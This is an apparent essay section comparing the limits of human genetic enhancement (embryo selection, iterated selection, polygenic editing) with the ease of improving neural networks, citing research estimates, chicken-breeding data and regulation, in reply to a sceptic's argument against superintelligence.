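Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated the gain from embryo selection in the perfect case. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, reports that they simulated 10 million couples with a spread of 7.5 points and found the same gain of 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

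Estimates for real predictors have been lower. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) expected the top embryo to be only about 2.5 IQ points above the average, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They also tested height predictions in 28 large families with adult children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family's average in five. If every family had ten children, random guesses would have picked the tallest in about three.

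*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a study of siblings to estimate the upper limit of polygenic scores for IQ. In that study, the common variants these scores use could explain at most 14 per cent of the differences in IQ. By the essay's calculation, choosing among ten embryos would gain 6 IQ points with a score that reached this limit, and about 3.5 with a 2022 score. The essay compares these gains with the 8 points by which a person's IQ result typically changes when she retakes the test a month later.

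A newer score seems to have passed that limit already. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested it in two groups of siblings and reports in its abstract a within-family association with general ability of about 0.45, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. If a sibling whose score is one population standard deviation higher has an ability 0.45 standard deviations higher, selecting from ten embryos would give a gain of 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15, or about 7.4 points. The 0.71 is included because siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as the population's. The essay's limit was based on uncorrected test results, which explains part of the difference. The score is part of a commercial product whose full construction is secret, but the paper reports similar findings with a score built from public data.

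The practical gains are smaller because couples often have only about five embryos, and the best one may not survive. Allowing for these limits, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that selection with the predictors of 2016 would have raised a child's IQ by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Even perfect prediction wouldn't produce a superintelligent child in one generation. Choosing the best of a thousand embryos would add 3.24 × 7.5, or about 24 IQ points, so a couple whose children would otherwise average 100 could expect a child with an IQ of about 124. Understanding the genes better wouldn't raise this number, because perfect prediction already identifies the best embryo. The gain is limited because selection happens only once, among combinations of the parents' existing genes.

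### Selecting for many generations

Breeders of farm animals repeat selection over many generations. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised a commercial breed of chicken from 2005 alongside birds from a flock that nobody had bred for growth since 1957, and gave both the same feed. At eight weeks, the older type averaged 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. If the older birds' weights had a standard deviation of 15 per cent, the modern average was about 24 standard deviations above theirs. No chicken in the 1957 flock could have been close to that size. Breeders improved animals by selection for centuries before anyone knew what DNA was, which is good evidence against premise 2.

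Human generations are much too long for this, but Shulman and Bostrom discuss a workaround called iterated embryo selection. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) says the institute first described the idea in 2009.

1. Choose the embryos with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat.

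Ten rounds would take about five years instead of 250. If each round gained 3.5 points, the total would be 35, though later rounds would probably gain less as the variation ran out. The method depends on several breakthroughs in growing human eggs and sperm from stem cells. To avoid the harmful effects of inbreeding, scientists would also have to use many donors or be careful.

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded a company that tests embryos, has extrapolated much further. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), he suggested that someone with the better version of every relevant variant would be about 100 standard deviations above average, or more than 1,000 IQ points. Most people have roughly equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful variants, which largely cancel out, so someone with only helpful ones would be far above average. Similarly, 10,000 heads in 10,000 coin tosses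 would be 100 standard deviations above the expected 5,000, because the standard deviation is 50. Hsu acknowledged that IQ scores may have no meaning at such a level.

His arithmetic is right if the effects of genetic variants add up, but nobody has tested whether they do so that far from the average. Even the most intelligent of 8 billion people should be only about 6 standard deviations above it. For example, two variants might each raise the level of a brain chemical that most people have too little of, so that either one helps but both together raise it too much. Such interactions may be rare in ordinary genomes but still matter greatly in one with thousands of changes.

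Chicken breeders dealt with this problem by weighing birds in every generation, so they would have noticed if selection had stopped working. With iterated embryo selection, no embryo would grow into a person between rounds. Scientists would keep using a score based on ordinary people to choose among embryos that were less and less like those people, and could find out only at the end whether the score was still accurate.

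Selection can also have side effects. Modern meat chickens often have leg and heart problems because they grow so fast. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, for example from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent, because some of the same variants affect both. The 2026 study found no evidence of substantial harmful side effects from variants linked to general ability. This is reassuring about one round of selection among ordinary embryos, but it is much weaker evidence about ten rounds.

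### Editing genes directly

Editing removes the need to wait for a good combination of genetic variants to turn up. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (*Nature*, 2025), Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that if doctors could safely edit many variants in an embryo, changing even a relatively small number could greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's and schizophrenia. They thought such editing might become feasible within three decades. In a commentary in the same journal, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called the technique unsafe and unproven.

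The study was about disease, and its results don't transfer easily to intelligence. Some variants have large effects on particular diseases, but the known common variants each have only a tiny effect on intelligence. Editing also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence and which are merely inherited alongside those that do, because editing the second kind won't raise it. Suppose doctors make 100 edits, each meant to add 0.2 IQ points. The child gains 20 points if every edited variant is a cause. If only a quarter are, she gains 5, and the other 75 edits expose her to a risk of damage without any benefit.

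So opacity is an obstacle to genetic editing, though not quite the one in premise 2. Doctors would need to know that a variant raises intelligence, but not how. Gradient descent gives developers this kind of information about every weight in a network.

### Where people and networks differ

| | People | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers can change | A few places in an embryo's DNA, with a risk of damage | Every weight, the architecture and the data |
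| Length of a trial | About 20 years | Minutes for a small network, months for the largest |
| Number of trials | Few, and each one is a person | Hundreds or thousands in one project |
| Copying a success | A clone shares the genes but has to learn everything again | A copy has all the same abilities |
| Limits on size | The skull, birth and the body's energy supply | Hardware, money and data |
| Ethics and law | Many countries forbid heritable editing | No comparable ban on changing a network |

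The length of each trial probably matters most for engineering by trial and error. A researcher who can train a small network in 20 minutes could do more than 650,000 runs, one after another, in a human generation of 25 years. This somewhat overstates the advantage of working with networks, because a change that helps a small network may not help a large one. But even if she learned something useful about large networks from only one run in a thousand, she would learn about 650 things in the time it takes to raise one child and measure the result.

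The ability to copy AI systems weakens one of Chiang's arguments. He suggests that because only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, developers might have to create several thousand AI systems of human ability to get one that could do the same. That may be true of the first such system, but developers could then copy it as often as their hardware allowed, whereas a university has to train every new physicist from the beginning.

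Size is also much easier to change in networks than in brains. Evolution took millions of years to make the human brain about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and parents can't choose how large their child's brain will be. Developers choose how many weights a network has, as they did when they made Chinchilla a quarter the size of Gopher.

The law makes the lack of superintelligent humans especially weak evidence about what is technically possible. China jailed the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he edited embryos that became babies. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) describes how countries including Britain, France and Australia allow parents to select embryos only to avoid disease. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* considers whether to prohibit using polygenic scores on embryos or to allow it cautiously.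 There are good reasons to be careful with children, but these restrictions also mean that nobody has seriously tried to engineer the superintelligent humans whose absence sceptics cite.

Some of the differences help the sceptic. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation and natural selection removes those that usually do harm, so the genes that remain work in combination with a great variety of others. This is why adding up their separate effects gives useful predictions. Weights haven't been selected to work in different combinations, and exchanging half the weights of two networks trained from different random starts would probably ruin both. Nobody can therefore rank networks by adding up a fixed value for each weight. Gradient descent can estimate the effect of changing each weight, but only near the current weights, so it has to recalculate these estimates after every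 step.

Geneticists can also study people who already have the intelligence they are looking for. If they want a child with an IQ of 145, they can find out which genetic variants are more common among adults with that IQ. Developers can't study a superintelligence until somebody has built one. Geneticists would have the same problem with Hsu's person with an IQ above 1,000, since nobody has an IQ that high, but parents could choose a moderately more intelligent child without facing this problem.

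A person with improved genes would also start with an ordinary human brain and grow up among other people. She would probably still want friends, get bored and care what others thought of her, even if nobody had planned it. A network has neither a human brain nor a human upbringing, so its developers have to train it to have the aims they want. This makes it harder to build a superintelligence with chosen aims, though it doesn't make the network harder to improve.
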